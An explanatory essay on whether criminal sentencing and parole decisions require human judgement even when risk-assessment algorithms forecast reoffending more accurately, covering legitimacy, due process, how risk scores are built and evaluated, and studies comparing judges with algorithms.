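# Why criminal sentencing and parole may require human judgement even when an algorithm is more accurate

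## The question, and what legitimacy asks of a decision to imprison

Risk-assessment tools are questionnaires or statistical models that estimate how likely a person is to reoffend. Judges use them at sentencing, and parole boards use them when deciding whether to release a prisoner before the sentence ends. Some of the tools forecast reoffending better than the officials who use them. If a parole board exists to release prisoners who won't reoffend and hold the rest, and a tool sorts them better, it isn't obvious why the state should keep the board.

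Laqueur and Copus (2022), in *An Algorithmic Assessment of Parole Decisions*, trained a machine-learning model on 4,168 men whom New York's parole board released between 2012 and 2015, to predict arrests within three years of release. The board's release rate averaged about 20 per cent. They estimated that the board could have more than doubled that rate, with no rise in the arrest rate overall or for violent felonies, by releasing prisoners in order of predicted risk, lowest first.

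Any such estimate is uncertain because nobody can observe what the men who stayed in prison would have done if released. Laqueur and Copus therefore checked the model against 6,784 men whom the board refused parole and who left prison when their sentences ended. It predicted their arrests well overall but slightly underestimated arrests for violence. The main result held even when the researchers assumed that the refused men were twice as risky as the model predicted. They do not propose letting the model decide, and they point out that the law lets the board consider things other than risk, such as retribution. The gap may therefore come partly from the board's other aims and only partly from bad forecasting.

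### Who decides, and on what material

A judge passes sentence after a conviction, usually within a range the legislature has set for the crime. The judge first considers the offence and what makes it more or less serious than others of its kind, then the person's record and circumstances. In many American courts, a probation officer presents this information in a report, which may include a risk score. The score is a risk assessment tool's output for that person, typically a number that places them in a low, moderate or high band.

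Some prison sentences fix the release date in advance, while others set a minimum and a maximum, such as 15 years to life, and let a parole board decide when to release the person within that range. In *Parole in Perspective*, a report for the Prison Policy Initiative, which campaigns against mass incarceration, Wang (2025) surveyed the 35 American states where boards still have this discretion. Governors help choose the members in 34 of them. Alabama's board has three seats and California's has 21. In 24 of the states, the board must find something like a reasonable probability that the applicant will not break the law. In all 35, it must also consider the seriousness of the crime, the criminal record or both, which the judge has already weighed. Wang found grant rates from 4 per cent in South Carolina to 76 per cent in Wyoming, though the comparison is rough because states count hearings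 differently.

In its parole statute, the Colorado General Assembly found that actuarial tools predict reoffending "with significantly greater accuracy than professional judgment alone". It made the risk of reoffending the parole board's central consideration and required the board to use a scale that state officials build and regularly revalidate. But it still kept the board. Members weigh the score along with ten other kinds of material, including the victim's testimony, the prisoner's conduct inside and the plan for life after release, and they have to record their reasons when they depart from the guidelines. Part of the legislators' stated reason is that tools and human judgement together give the best outcomes. This defence of the board depends on results, so it would no longer hold if the tool alone came to do better than the combination.

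Other states give the score more weight. Hawaii's parole board must release an applicant the tool classifies as low-risk unless certain exceptions apply or the board can show good cause, and Louisiana requires a low score for parole.

### Correct decisions and legitimate ones

Suppose a man has robbed a shop. Camera footage clearly shows that he did it, and the usual sentence is three years. A government official watches the footage and signs an order, and the police take the man to prison for three years. A court would have convicted him and given him the same term, so there is nothing wrong with the result. Almost everyone would still say that the state has wronged him. Nobody told him the charge or let him answer it, and the official had no right to send him to prison.

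The decision about the robber was correct, because the facts and the law called for it, but it was not legitimate. Legitimacy is an institution's moral right to make a decision and enforce it. A decision can also be legitimate but incorrect, as when a court convicts an innocent person after a fair trial. Legitimacy differs from perceived legitimacy, people's belief that an institution is rightful, which researchers can measure with surveys. *Artificial Intelligence and Sentencing*, a chapter in a book that Ryberg and Roberts edited, makes the same distinction between normative and empirical legitimacy. The public might come to trust a sentencing machine or distrust a scrupulous court, but neither would settle who ought to decide.

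Much of what the robber missed is called due process, the procedure the state owes a person before it takes away their liberty. Huq, in *A Right to a Human Decision* (2020), describes its core in American law as "notice and some kind of hearing". The person learns what the state proposes to do and gets a chance to answer. How much of a hearing the state owes varies, and a parole hearing is much more limited than a trial.

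People disagree about why the state owes anyone these procedures. On one view, procedure matters only because it produces correct results. The accused knows things that the police do not, and questioning exposes bad evidence. If so, a hearing that could not change the result would be pointless, and a machine that made fewer mistakes would be a better procedure. On the other view, the state also owes the procedure to the person, whatever the result.

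The UK Supreme Court considered both views in *Osborn v The Parole Board* (2013), where three prisoners complained that the board had refused to hear them in person. A lower-court judge had asked how far a hearing would help the board to decide better. Lord Reed, with whom the other four justices agreed, accepted that hearings improve decisions but said they serve at least two other values. One is the rule of law, since officials who have to listen are more likely to act as the law requires. The other is respect for the person whose rights are at stake, who ought to be able to take part in the decision. He illustrated this second value with an old judicial remark that God heard Adam before passing sentence on him, although an omniscient God had nothing to learn from the hearing. Under the Parole Board's *Oral hearings practice guidance*, which applied the ruling, members could no longer refuse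 a hearing on the ground that it would make no material difference to the outcome.

A defender of the results-only view can reply that people want even a perfect judge to listen because every judge they have known was fallible, and that this habit is sensible. Lord Reed's reasoning also rests partly on results. He ties the right to prisoners who have "something useful to contribute", and he mentions that resentment at unfair procedures may harm rehabilitation. The shop robber's case is harder to explain this way. Most people think he has a complaint even if the official made no mistake and never does such a thing again. This intuition proves nothing by itself, but the argument for human judgement depends on taking it seriously.

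### The argument in steps

1. The state must justify imprisonment to the person it imprisons.
2. That justification depends partly on how the state reaches the decision.
3. Only a human being can meet some of the conditions on how the state reaches it.
4. So greater accuracy alone does not entitle a machine to decide.

Under Premise 1, the state owes the prisoner a justification. The legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron, whom Lord Reed quotes, contrasts applying a rule to a person with deciding what to do about a rabid animal or a dilapidated house, to which nobody owes an explanation. A critic who thinks that only its overall benefits can justify punishment will say that the state owes its justification to the public, and to the prisoner only as a member of it. Premise 2 applies the second view of procedure to prison, so anyone who holds the results-only view will reject it.

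The first two premises are enough to establish the conclusion as worded. If legitimacy depends on anything besides correctness, accuracy alone entitles nobody to decide, human or machine. Premise 3 adds a reason to think that machines will never meet all the other conditions for legitimacy. Without it, engineers could hope to build a machine that took in what the prisoner had to say, gave its reasons and met every other condition, and there would then be no case for requiring a human.

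Premise 3 is also the most disputed of the three. The story of Adam does not support it, because the judge who owes Adam a hearing is not human. Cox (2026), in *Hardwiring Hercules?*, sorts the disputants into "humanists" and "machinists". When humanists name something valuable in human decisions, such as openness or respect for dignity, machinists reply that human minds are opaque too and that human officials also treat people with contempt. On this view, people have a right to a better decision but not to a human one. Cox finds this reply unsatisfying because people are often unsure what would count as better, and a builder usually has to fix a machine's objective before it handles any cases.

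Huq makes the most careful legal case for machine decisions. He considers the possible grounds for a right to a human decision, from accuracy to effects on society at large, and finds that none supports a general right. He proposes instead a right to a "well-calibrated machine decision", one that also builds in due process, privacy and equality. Yet he concedes more than this conclusion suggests. He finds it hard to make sense of a hearing with no human there to listen or to read what the prisoner has written, and he would keep machines away from decisions that involve morally charged judgements. He thinks machines could plausibly make predictions for use in sentencing, but on many accounts of punishment the sentence itself is plainly a morally charged judgement.

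A defender of premise 3 needs a condition that no improvement in performance could satisfy. In *Artificial Intelligence and Role-Reversible Judgment*, Brennan-Marquez and Henderson (2019) argue that a judge should be someone who could stand in the defendant's place, and they suggest that the legal system will be ready for robot judges when it has robot defendants. A machine cannot go to prison, so it fails their condition however well it reasons.

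### Deciding, overriding and answering

Calls for "human judgement" cover several different demands, and people who defend one often switch to another. Some people say that a person must consider the case and decide it, with or without seeing an algorithm's score. Others ask only that an official be able to override what the software proposes. A third group wants an identifiable person to be answerable for the decision, which means having to explain and defend it and take the consequences if it was wrong.

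In law, deciding a case, explaining the decision, answering for it and having the power to override it do not always go together. Jurors decide, but nobody can make them explain their verdict. Under the English law that Lord Reed described in 2013, prisoners serving fixed terms of a year or more left prison automatically at the halfway point. Parliament answered for the rule, but no official considered whether each prisoner should go. An official who signs off a hundred recommendations in a morning can override any of them but decides almost nothing. Walton argues in *The Decision No One Authored*, a self-published preprint, that someone in this position may have the power to override and remain answerable afterwards, yet never exercise judgement about the values on which the decision depends. In parole, those values include how much risk is too much, which the people who set the tool's cut-off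 may have settled years earlier. Huq similarly argues that claims to a human decision are really about when humans are involved, since people have always been involved in building the machine.

These demands need different arguments to support them, so it matters which one is being made. If the worry is that the machine makes mistakes, a power to override it is enough, and that power becomes less useful as mistakes become rarer. If the prisoner is owed a hearing by the person with the power to decide, a power to override seems insufficient. A demand for answerability may be compatible with leaving every case to a formula, provided that someone is answerable for the formula.

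Any of the three requirements can be absolute or can give way. Most people treat trial before conviction as absolute, and would require it even if the police never arrested the wrong person. A requirement that can give way is still a real reason for a human decision, but it must be weighed against the extra errors. If the board needlessly holds enough people whom the machine would have released, their years in prison outweigh it. *Role-Reversibility, AI, and Equitable Justice* (Henderson and Brennan-Marquez, 2023) gives what it calls a "deontic" reason, one that rests on duty and would survive even if machines became "demonstrably superior". A duty need not be absolute, since people rightly break promises to save a life. If this one can give way, a large enough gain in accuracy could justify using the machine, though the prisoner would still lose something that the state ought to acknowledge.

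### Why assume a good tool

The Council on Criminal Justice's *Recommendation 10* says that risk tools analyse reoffending more accurately than parole board members do, but warns that tools without rigorous validation can worsen racial disparities. Cox notes that the developer of COMPAS, which New York's board uses, has kept its method secret for business reasons. These are good reasons to repair a tool or stop using it, but poor reasons for a permanent human role, because better validation would fix the first problem and publishing the formula would fix the second. Brennan-Marquez and Henderson call such practical arguments for human judgement "certainly valid today", in a passage quoted in a review in the online journal Jotwell, but they likewise go on to ask what should happen if those arguments stop being valid.

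A fair test of the case for human judgement assumes a tool that forecasts better than any parole board, whose scores match outcomes in every racial group, and whose workings anyone can inspect, even if no such tool exists. Some objections to letting the tool decide would still apply. The National Institute of Corrections, a US federal agency, reminds boards that a tool's conclusions apply to groups of people with shared characteristics, while a board decides about one person. Better data would make the forecast more accurate, but it would still be data about other people.

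Even if we make generous assumptions about the machine, we should not idealise the people it would replace. The philosopher Vincent Chiao argues that computers at sentencing should be compared with courts as they are. The chapter *Artificial Intelligence and Sentencing* replies that nobody can tell whether a change is an improvement without knowing the ideal it is meant to approach. Both points seem right, because the ideal determines what counts as better, and existing courts and parole boards are what a machine would replace. In New York, according to a report that Laqueur and Copus cite, a single parole commissioner's caseload has at times exceeded 1,000. Wang found that applicants in Alabama, Georgia and Texas cannot attend a hearing, and the board decides from the file.

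## How a risk score is made, and whether it predicts better than judges

To build a risk-assessment tool, researchers collect the files of perhaps several thousand people who left custody some years ago and look up which of them reoffended. They then search for a rule that would have separated the two groups using only facts on file when they left. When an official applies that rule to a new prisoner, the score describes how people with similar files behaved.

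### From old files to a score

The people who build a risk score have to decide what counts as reoffending. They might count any new arrest, only convictions, or only a return to prison, and follow people for one year or for three. The choice makes a large difference to the score. *The limits of human predictions of recidivism* (Lin, Jung and colleagues, 2020) used records of 1,000 defendants from Broward County, Florida. Within two years, police had rearrested 48 per cent of them for some crime, but only 11 per cent for a violent one. Tools built to predict these two outcomes would give the same person very different probabilities, even though both could be accurate.

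The builders also choose the inputs, which nearly always include age and criminal record. Some tools add things that can change, such as employment, drinking and friends, partly because a probation officer may be able to help change them.

Software then works out how much each input should count. One common method, logistic regression, gives every input a weight, adds up the weighted inputs to get a total *s*, and turns the total into a probability:

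probability = 1 / (1 + e^(−s)), where e is about 2.718

The software finds the weights that make these probabilities best fit the old files. Suppose the resulting rule starts at −1, adds 0.2 for each previous arrest and subtracts 0.05 for each year of age above 20. A 25-year-old with four arrests gets a total of −0.45, which converts to a 39 per cent chance of reoffending. A 45-year-old with the same record gets −1.45, or 19 per cent. Careful builders then test the rule on people whose files they didn't use to fit it, because a rule can match the files it was fitted to partly by luck.

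The last step is to sort the probabilities into low, moderate and high risk. The data don't determine the cut-offs. A lower cut-off for "high" puts more of the people who will reoffend in that category, but also more people who won't. *Man and Machine*, a review of research on prediction in the courts (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026), treats the choice of cut-off as a question of values that can't be settled with evidence.

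COMPAS (Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions), the best-known commercial tool, follows this pattern. Equivant, a private company, owns it. According to *Understanding risk with FOTRES?*, its core version uses defendants' answers to 137 questions put to them after arrest, including whether their parents ever went to jail or prison and how many of their friends take illegal drugs. One model forecasts reoffending in general and another forecasts violence. Each produces a score from 1 to 10, labelled low (1 to 4), medium (5 to 7) or high (8 to 10). The scores are deciles, which rank a person against a comparison group. A score of 8 places someone above roughly 70 per cent of that group, but a busy reader could easily mistake it for an 80 per cent chance of reoffending.

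The defendant in the Loomis case challenged Equivant's secrecy about its method in court. Researchers who have tried to reconstruct the method think it is close to a simple weighted sum. The forecast also uses less information than the 137 questions suggest. Holsinger, Lowenkamp and colleagues point out in *A Rejoinder to Dressel and Farid* that COMPAS collects a lot of information about changeable circumstances but uses relatively little of it in the overall risk score.

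The Public Safety Assessment (PSA), which courts use before trial, is much more open. A Santa Fe Institute presentation lists its nine inputs, which include past convictions and missed court dates but not employment or education. Its builders appear to have used logistic regression and rounded the results to whole numbers so that anyone can add up the points.

Neither tool uses modern machine learning, in which software searches for complicated combinations of inputs that nobody specified in advance. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi found only one such system in real use for forecasting crime, at Pennsylvania's parole board. Simulations give mixed evidence on whether the newer methods are better at forecasting crime, perhaps because a criminal file contains only a few simple facts. Yet the most impressive results against judges and parole boards come from machine-learning models that researchers built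 for the purpose. These results show how well a court's tool could predict, but they are much weaker evidence about the tools courts already have.

### What "accurate" means

A tool is calibrated if its probabilities match what happens, so that about 30 per cent of the people it scores at 30 per cent reoffend. Anyone who intends to act on a score needs the tool to be calibrated, but according to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, very few studies that test the tools report calibration.

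Most studies of risk scores report the AUC ("area under the curve"), which measures how well a score ranks people by risk. It is the chance that a randomly chosen person who reoffended had a higher score than a randomly chosen person who did not, with a tie usually counting as half. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1.

A tool can have a good AUC and poor calibration, or the reverse. If you halved every probability from a well-calibrated tool, the order of the prisoners would stay the same and so would the AUC, but the forecasts would be too low. If 30 per cent of prisoners reoffend, a tool that gives every prisoner a score of 30 per cent is perfectly calibrated but does not help in choosing whom to release.

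Risk assessment tools in use rank people moderately well. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite a review of six pretrial tools with AUCs from 0.64 to 0.73, and another of nine sentencing tools with AUCs from 0.57 to 0.75 in studies of more than 500 people. If a tool with an AUC of 0.70 compares one person who goes on to reoffend with one who doesn't, it ranks them in the wrong order three times in ten.

Newspapers and sales brochures tend to report accuracy as the percentage of forecasts that were correct. Suppose 300 of 1,000 prisoners would reoffend if released. A tool flags 400 prisoners as high risk, of whom 200 would reoffend. A parole board also flags 400, of whom 170 would reoffend. The table also includes a rule that takes no effort, predicting that nobody will reoffend.

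| | Flagged | Reoffenders caught | False positives | Misses | Correct forecasts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool | 400 | 200 | 200 | 100 | 70% |
| Board | 400 | 170 | 230 | 130 | 64% |
| "Nobody will reoffend" | 0 | 0 | 0 | 300 | 70% |

A false positive is a person classed as high risk who would not have reoffended. The tool makes 30 fewer false positives than the board and 30 fewer misses, but its percentage of correct forecasts only equals that of a rule that flags nobody. That percentage counts imprisoning someone needlessly and missing someone dangerous as equal errors. When most people don't reoffend, a forecaster can also score well on it by never predicting that anyone will. Forecasting this way doesn't raise the AUC. If "flagged" and "not flagged" are the only two scores, the AUC is 0.69 for the tool, 0.62 for the board and 0.5 for the rule that flags nobody.

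We can compare the tool and the board directly because both flag the same number of people. If the board flagged 200 and the tool 400, the tool would probably identify more reoffenders but also produce more false positives. We could not then say which was better without deciding how many needless detentions are justified to prevent one crime.

### Professionals, volunteers and formulas

The debate about formulas and experts is much older than COMPAS. Holsinger and colleagues trace research on the predictive power of risk instruments to Burgess's work in 1928. In 1954 the psychologist Paul Meehl compared clinical prediction, in which a professional studies a case and judges it, with statistical prediction, in which a fixed rule combines the facts. The rule generally did at least as well. Grove and colleagues pooled many such comparisons in 2000, and Ægisdóttir and colleagues pooled 41 in 2006.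 Both analyses favoured the formulas. Lin and colleagues report that the 2006 analysis found formulas "clearly superior" for predicting violence and other crime.

One reason a formula can predict better than an expert is that it gives a previous conviction the same weight on Friday afternoon as on Monday morning, and an expert doesn't. But much of the research comparing the two concerns medical and psychological forecasts. It supports a presumption that formulas also predict better than judges, which researchers then have to test.

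*The accuracy, fairness, and limits of predicting recidivism* (Dressel and Farid, 2018) appeared to show that people recruited online could predict reoffending about as well as the COMPAS risk score. Each of 400 volunteers read 50 short descriptions of real defendants from Broward County, which gave seven facts, including age, sex and criminal record. The volunteers then said whether each defendant would commit another crime within two years. They were right 62 per cent of the time on average. When the researchers pooled the answers for each defendant, accuracy rose to 67 per cent, compared with 65.2 per cent for COMPAS. The researchers also fitted a formula to the seven facts and got 66.6 per cent. Chicago Policy Review's *Can an Algorithm Identify Repeat Offenders?* reports that a formula using only age and the number of previous convictions did about as well as COMPAS. In Dartmouth's *Court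 Software May Be No More Accurate than Web Survey Takers* (2018), Dressel concluded that courts should question the whole practice of using such tools.

That claim goes further than the results support. Two of them show that COMPAS's extra questions add little and that a short formula can match it. They give a court good reason not to pay for COMPAS, but no reason to prefer a judge to the formula. Only the volunteers' result bears on judges, and Holsinger and colleagues criticised it strongly. They have spent much of their careers developing and studying risk tools, which gives them a stake, though they say they have no ties to COMPAS. They objected that Dressel and Farid had done part of the volunteers' work by leaving nearly everything irrelevant out of the descriptions. The volunteers also learned after every answer whether they had been right. A judge has to pick the useful facts out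 of a thick file and rarely learns whether the forecast was right. The 67 per cent is also the accuracy of the volunteers' pooled answers, whereas a judge usually decides alone.

Lin and colleagues tested these objections with 645 online participants. Only some of them learned after each answer whether they had been right. For two of the four sets of records, some participants read the short description and others read a longer one that drew on ten risk factors, such as work and drug use. The base rate, the share of people who reoffended, ranged from 9 to 48 per cent, and the researchers told all participants what it was.

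Under the original conditions, the replication produced the original result, with participants right 64 per cent of the time and COMPAS 65. The gap widened in forecasts of violent crime, where the base rate was 11 per cent. COMPAS was right 89 per cent of the time, participants who received feedback 83 per cent, and those who didn't 60 per cent. Participants without feedback predicted far too many arrests, even though they knew that only about one defendant in nine had been arrested for violence. But the 89 per cent is misleading in the same way as the earlier example in the table, because predicting no violence at all would have been right just as often.

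The results on ranking avoid that problem. In one set of records, 9 per cent of people on probation later went back to prison. Lin and colleagues measured what share of those who went back were in the half that each forecaster rated riskiest. A random half would contain 50 per cent of them. The half chosen by participants who had read the longer descriptions, without feedback, contained 58 per cent. The figure was 74 per cent for the Level of Service Inventory–Revised, a widely used commercial questionnaire, and 80 per cent for the researchers' own formula. In another set of records the figures were much closer, at 57, 62 and 66 per cent respectively. The formula improved when it had more facts, but the participants hardly did.

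None of these participants was a judge. Lin and colleagues mention several studies in which tools also predicted better than judges and correctional officers. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, reviewing the experiments as a whole in 2026, call the findings mixed. They think Dressel and Farid's volunteers probably did well because they received feedback. If so, courts could give judges feedback too. Lin and colleagues suggest that judges record their forecasts and later learn the outcomes. They expect this to reduce the tendency to overestimate risk, but they are less hopeful about teaching people to rank offenders by risk.

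### Comparing a formula with real judges

Studies of real judges instead of volunteers have the same problem Laqueur and Copus faced with New York's parole board: nobody can see what a detained person would have done if released.

Suppose 100 men have identical files. A judge jails the 20 who make threats in court, 14 of whom would have committed a crime if released. The judge releases the other 80, and 16 of them, or 20 per cent, commit a crime. A researcher who has only the files will assume that the jailed men also posed a 20 per cent risk, and will estimate that four of them would have committed a crime, when the true number is 14. The judge will look needlessly harsh because the files don't record the threats.

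*Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2018) reduces this problem by studying decisions to jail or release defendants before trial in New York City. *Empirical Analysis of Prediction Mistakes in New York City Pretrial Data* (Rambachan and Ludwig, 2024) explains that judges there base the decision on whether a defendant would fail to appear in court. Comparing judges with an algorithm is therefore fairer here than at sentencing, because forecasting is most of the judge's task.

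Courts assign cases to judges more or less at random, and some judges release many more people than others. Kleinberg and colleagues used both facts to test whether predicted risk could improve on judges' decisions. They started with defendants whom a lenient judge had released, because those defendants' outcomes were on record. They then simulated jailing some of them, starting with the highest predicted risk, until the jailing rate equaled that of a strict judge. Similar defendants went before both judges, so the researchers could compare the simulated result with what the strict judge achieved. By using predicted risk to choose whom else to jail, strict judges could have prevented just as much misconduct while jailing fewer than half as many additional people.

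The reason was that strict judges jailed extra people from all levels of predicted risk, rather than only the next riskiest defendants. Judges in general released defendants with a predicted risk of 75 per cent almost as often as those with a risk of 48 per cent. They gave too much weight to the current charge, so they tended to release high-risk people facing minor charges and hold low-risk people facing serious ones.

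Kleinberg and colleagues estimated that releasing defendants across the whole system in order of predicted risk could cut misconduct by up to 24.7 per cent without jailing more people, or cut jailing by up to 41.9 per cent without any more misconduct. These are the favourable estimates; in the least favourable case, where every jailed defendant would have offended if released, the gains fell to 14.4 and 18.5 per cent. Information known only to the judges could not explain these remaining gains. However, "misconduct" in this study mostly means missing a court date.

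The researchers also trained a model to copy the judges' decisions instead of predicting what defendants would do. Even this copy did better than the judges. It had learned their general policy, including its mistaken weights, but applied it consistently. A good part of the judges' error therefore seems to be noise, meaning variation in their decisions unrelated to differences between defendants.

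Manchanda, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?*, found the same unevenness in about 22,000 bail decisions by 21 magistrates in Harris County, Texas. On similar cases, one magistrate ruled the same way 76 per cent of the time, but different magistrates agreed only about 55 per cent of the time. The researchers did not test whose forecasts were better, and two magistrates may disagree because one tolerates more risk. Some of the apparent noise also had reasons. Between 2 and 33 per cent of decisions, depending on the magistrate, fitted no simple rule. The researchers read the records for a sample of these and traced every one to a mistake in the data, charges in another county, or a detail that the magistrate had mentioned but the database lacked.

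Some judges predict misconduct better than others. Rambachan later reanalysed the New York data with weaker assumptions about what the judges were trying to achieve. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report his estimate that at least 20 per cent of judges make systematic errors in predicting misconduct. Courthouse News' *Can algorithms help judges make decisions* quotes him as saying at least 32 per cent, so the exact share is uncertain. Results were clearly better when a model decided the kinds of case in which judges make systematic errors than when judges decided every case. Whether it was also better for the model to decide every case depended on how much harm one attributes to jailing a person needlessly. Another study in the review, by Angelova and colleagues, found that a minority of the 62 judges it covered did better than the algorithm. Those judges seemed to make good use of facts that the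 algorithm lacked, such as aggravating circumstances, while weaker judges put weight on an out-of-state address, which predicts very little.

### Arrest is not offending

All these studies check forecasts against official records, which show only what the authorities noticed. Most studies of reoffending use a new arrest or conviction. The police never learn of many crimes, and they sometimes arrest people who have done nothing. If "reoffending" in the 1,000-prisoner example means arrest, some of the tool's 200 false positives may have committed undetected crimes. Cofone and Khern-am-nuai (2026) write in *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice* that there are no reliable data on who commits crimes, only on who gets arrested. They argue that measured accuracy is therefore a poor standard for judging a tool, particularly where police arrest some groups more readily than others.

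Using arrests to measure reoffending can bias a comparison between judges and algorithms in the algorithm's favour, because the algorithm was trained to predict arrests. A judge might discount a young man's minor arrests because police stop everyone on his street. That judge may predict his behaviour better than the algorithm does and still score lower. It is unclear whether many judges reason this way, and the evidence that they fixate on the current charge does not suggest unusual insight.

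The problem is smallest when the outcome being predicted doesn't depend on the police. A court knows who failed to turn up, so Dyevre and Shahvaroughi trust studies of missed court dates more than studies of arrest. They also put more trust in studies of parole breaches, although many breaches are recorded only if a parole officer reports them.

### Bail, sentencing and parole

The evidence that algorithms predict more accurately than judges is strongest for bail. The New York result uses a well-recorded outcome, holds even under the least favourable assumption about the people who stayed in jail, and concerns a decision that depends mostly on a forecast. Kleinberg and colleagues found something similar in a national dataset. A well-built model can forecast missed court dates better than the typical judge, but a particular county's points system may not. In a trial in Wisconsin, the PSA's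 recommendations produced more false positives than judges did on their own.

There is much less evidence on sentencing. The tools rank people better than chance, but comparing them with judges is harder, because judges don't usually write down a forecast, and the length of a sentence reflects the seriousness of the crime as well as the risk. Stevenson and Doleac simulated the use of Virginia's tool, which picks out lower-risk people for punishments other than prison. They found that following the tool every time would have meant less imprisonment and slightly more reoffending, a result Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe as tentative. This isn't evidence that the tool forecasts better than judges, though the state might welcome the trade-off. The simulation also assumed that people in prison would have behaved like released people with the same score, an assumption that failed in the example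 of the 20 men who made threats.

Sentencing also requires a longer forecast than most of this research covers. The Broward County records track people for two years. A judge considering a six-year term to protect the public needs to know how dangerous the defendant will be during those years and after them, when he will be older and may have changed. So the claim that tools predict better than sentencing judges rests mainly on how formulas have generally performed against experts and on experiments with volunteers. The claim is probably true, but nobody has shown it as directly as Kleinberg and colleagues did for bail.

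Parole falls somewhere between the two. The main evidence is Laqueur and Copus's study of New York. They checked their model against men who left prison after the board had refused them parole, a check the bail research lacks. The check is good but imperfect, because a man who serves his full sentence comes out older than he would have been on parole, and usually without a parole officer watching him. The study also measures arrests, covers one state's board, and tests a model the researchers built themselves, while the board uses COMPAS.

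Evidence about the tools that parole boards use is often much weaker. Louisiana replaced an old 13-item questionnaire with a tool called TIGER, which Louisiana State University built from the records of more than 100,000 released prisoners. LSU's *Justice Reinvestment* (2021), the university's own account, says that TIGER is at least 80 per cent accurate and that the old questionnaire was 62 per cent accurate, which one of TIGER's creators calls "about a coin flip". Neither figure means much without a base rate and a count of each kind of error. If 47 per cent of parolees return to prison within five years, as they did in Louisiana before TIGER, predicting that nobody will return is right 53 per cent of the time. Compared with that, 80 per cent would be very good, but LSU does not say whether its figure refers to the same outcome, and it does not report how TIGER's forecasts compare with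 the parole board's.

The same article quotes Keith Nordyke, TIGER's other creator, as saying that in 15 years of releases, no one convicted of second-degree murder returned to prison. A parole board that judged risk by how horrific the crime was would not have expected this, and the figure fits the New York finding that judges give too much weight to the charge. But it covers only the murderers Louisiana released, probably cautiously and after long sentences, so it doesn't show what those the board kept in prison would have done if released.

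## Why a forecast of reoffending does not settle a sentence

A judge usually has several purposes in sentencing an offender, and preventing the offender's next crime is only one of them. Lawyers and philosophers commonly list five. A forecast of reoffending helps a lot with one, a little with two, and not at all with the other two.

| Purpose | What the judge is trying to do | What a forecast contributes |
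|---|---|---|
| Desert | Match the punishment to the seriousness of the crime and the offender's blame for it | Nothing |
| Deterrence | Discourage this offender, and other people, from committing crimes | A little about this offender, nothing about other people |
| Incapacitation | Keep the offender away from possible victims | A great deal |
| Rehabilitation | Help the offender to stop offending | Who may need help, but not what would help |
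| Condemnation | Express the public's disapproval of the crime | Nothing |

Even where the aim is to prevent crime, a risk score is only part of what the judge needs. She may know that a man has a 40 per cent chance of reoffending without knowing how much another year in prison would lower it. One man with that score might stop offending if he got drug treatment, while another might leave prison more dangerous than he went in. To choose between sentences, she would want a forecast for each possible sentence, but the usual tools give only one forecast per person.

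### Risk and blame come apart

The simple tool from the earlier example scores people only on their age and previous arrests. Two 24-year-old men, each with two previous arrests, each break someone's jaw, and the tool gives both a 31 per cent chance of reoffending. One had waited outside a courthouse for a witness who testified against his brother. The other threw a single punch at a stranger who was taunting him about his mother's death. Even if the forecast is exactly right for both men, nearly every judge would punish the attack on the witness more heavily.

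A tool that also used data on motive might predict that men who attack witnesses are more likely to reoffend. The two scores would then differ, but for the wrong reason, because attacking a witness deserves the heavier sentence even if the attacker never offends again.

The less blameworthy person can have the higher risk score. A 20-year-old with five arrests for shoplifting keeps watch while an older cousin, who has threatened him, burgles a warehouse. A 50-year-old financial adviser with no record spends six years stealing the savings of thirty retired clients. A risk-assessment tool gives the lookout a 50 per cent chance of reoffending and the adviser 8 per cent, so a judge who based the sentences on risk alone would give the lookout the longer term. Age accounts for much of the gap. Youth raises the forecast, but courts often treat it as a reason for leniency, because young people are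 more impulsive and easier to pressure.

Under one popular compromise, desert sets a range for the sentence and risk determines the point within it. If the lookout deserves at most six months and the adviser between four and six years, the forecast can change each man's sentence within his range but can't make the lookout's longer than the adviser's. The forecast is useful here, but somebody has to decide first what range each man deserves.

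The ranges also matter when comparing forecasters. The philosopher Jesper Ryberg, writing in 2024 about when algorithms perform well enough to replace people at sentencing, points out that the harm of a false positive depends on what the court does with it. An error that adds four months to a sentence takes four months from the offender, and if the total is then more than the crime deserves, the state has also punished him more than it had a right to. So even the choice between two risk tools depends partly on a view about how much punishment crimes deserve.

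### No later event reveals the right sentence

Three years after a man leaves prison, a researcher can look up whether the police have arrested him again, but not whether he should have served three years instead of four. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi chose risk assessment as the test case for their review partly because reoffending gives a fairly clear benchmark, unlike the correctness of a legal decision.

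This is a problem for anyone who builds software that recommends the sentence itself. Courts in Malaysia have tried such software in drug and rape cases. If its builders call it accurate, they can only mean that its recommendations match something they have chosen to stand in for the right answer.

Judges' past sentences are the obvious stand-in for correct ones when testing sentencing software. Ryberg imagines a judge who gives eight months because of some bias and would otherwise have given six. If the software proposes six, a test of agreement with the judge counts the better sentence as a mistake. The result may also depend on which judges the software is compared with. *The Judge Variable* (2025) describes training a separate model on each judge's past rulings, then giving all the models the same case to see whether they differ. It proposes using models because real judges tend to take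 offence at being tested for consistency. Sentences are also hard to reproduce. *JPO* (2026) presents a model trained to predict criminal judgments step by step. Three legal experts rated its work on 800 cases without knowing which system had produced it. On average, they passed 88 per cent of its findings of fact but only 70 per cent of its sentences.

Using the average of many judges' sentences as the standard avoids having to pick one judge. *Evaluating Large Language Models as Judicial Decision-Makers* (2026) reports an experiment in which 123 retired judges and the AI models GPT, Gemini and Claude sentenced the offenders in two fictional cases, one of rape and one of violence. The models' sentences varied significantly less than the judges' did, and every model came closer to the judges' average than the judges themselves did. The paper says that nobody knows the correct sentence, but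 suggests that properly prompted models can sentence more accurately than human judges.

A program could pass that test without reading the file. Suppose five judges give a rapist 3, 4, 6, 7 and 10 years. Their average is 6 years, and their sentences differ from it by an average of 2 years. A program that prints "5 years" for every rape is only 1 year away, so it would pass. Averaging cancels random differences between judges, which is a good reason to trust the average over one judge picked at random, but it can't cancel an error they share. Many people who write about the ethics of punishment think courts imprison offenders for too long, and if they are right, the average sentence is too long.

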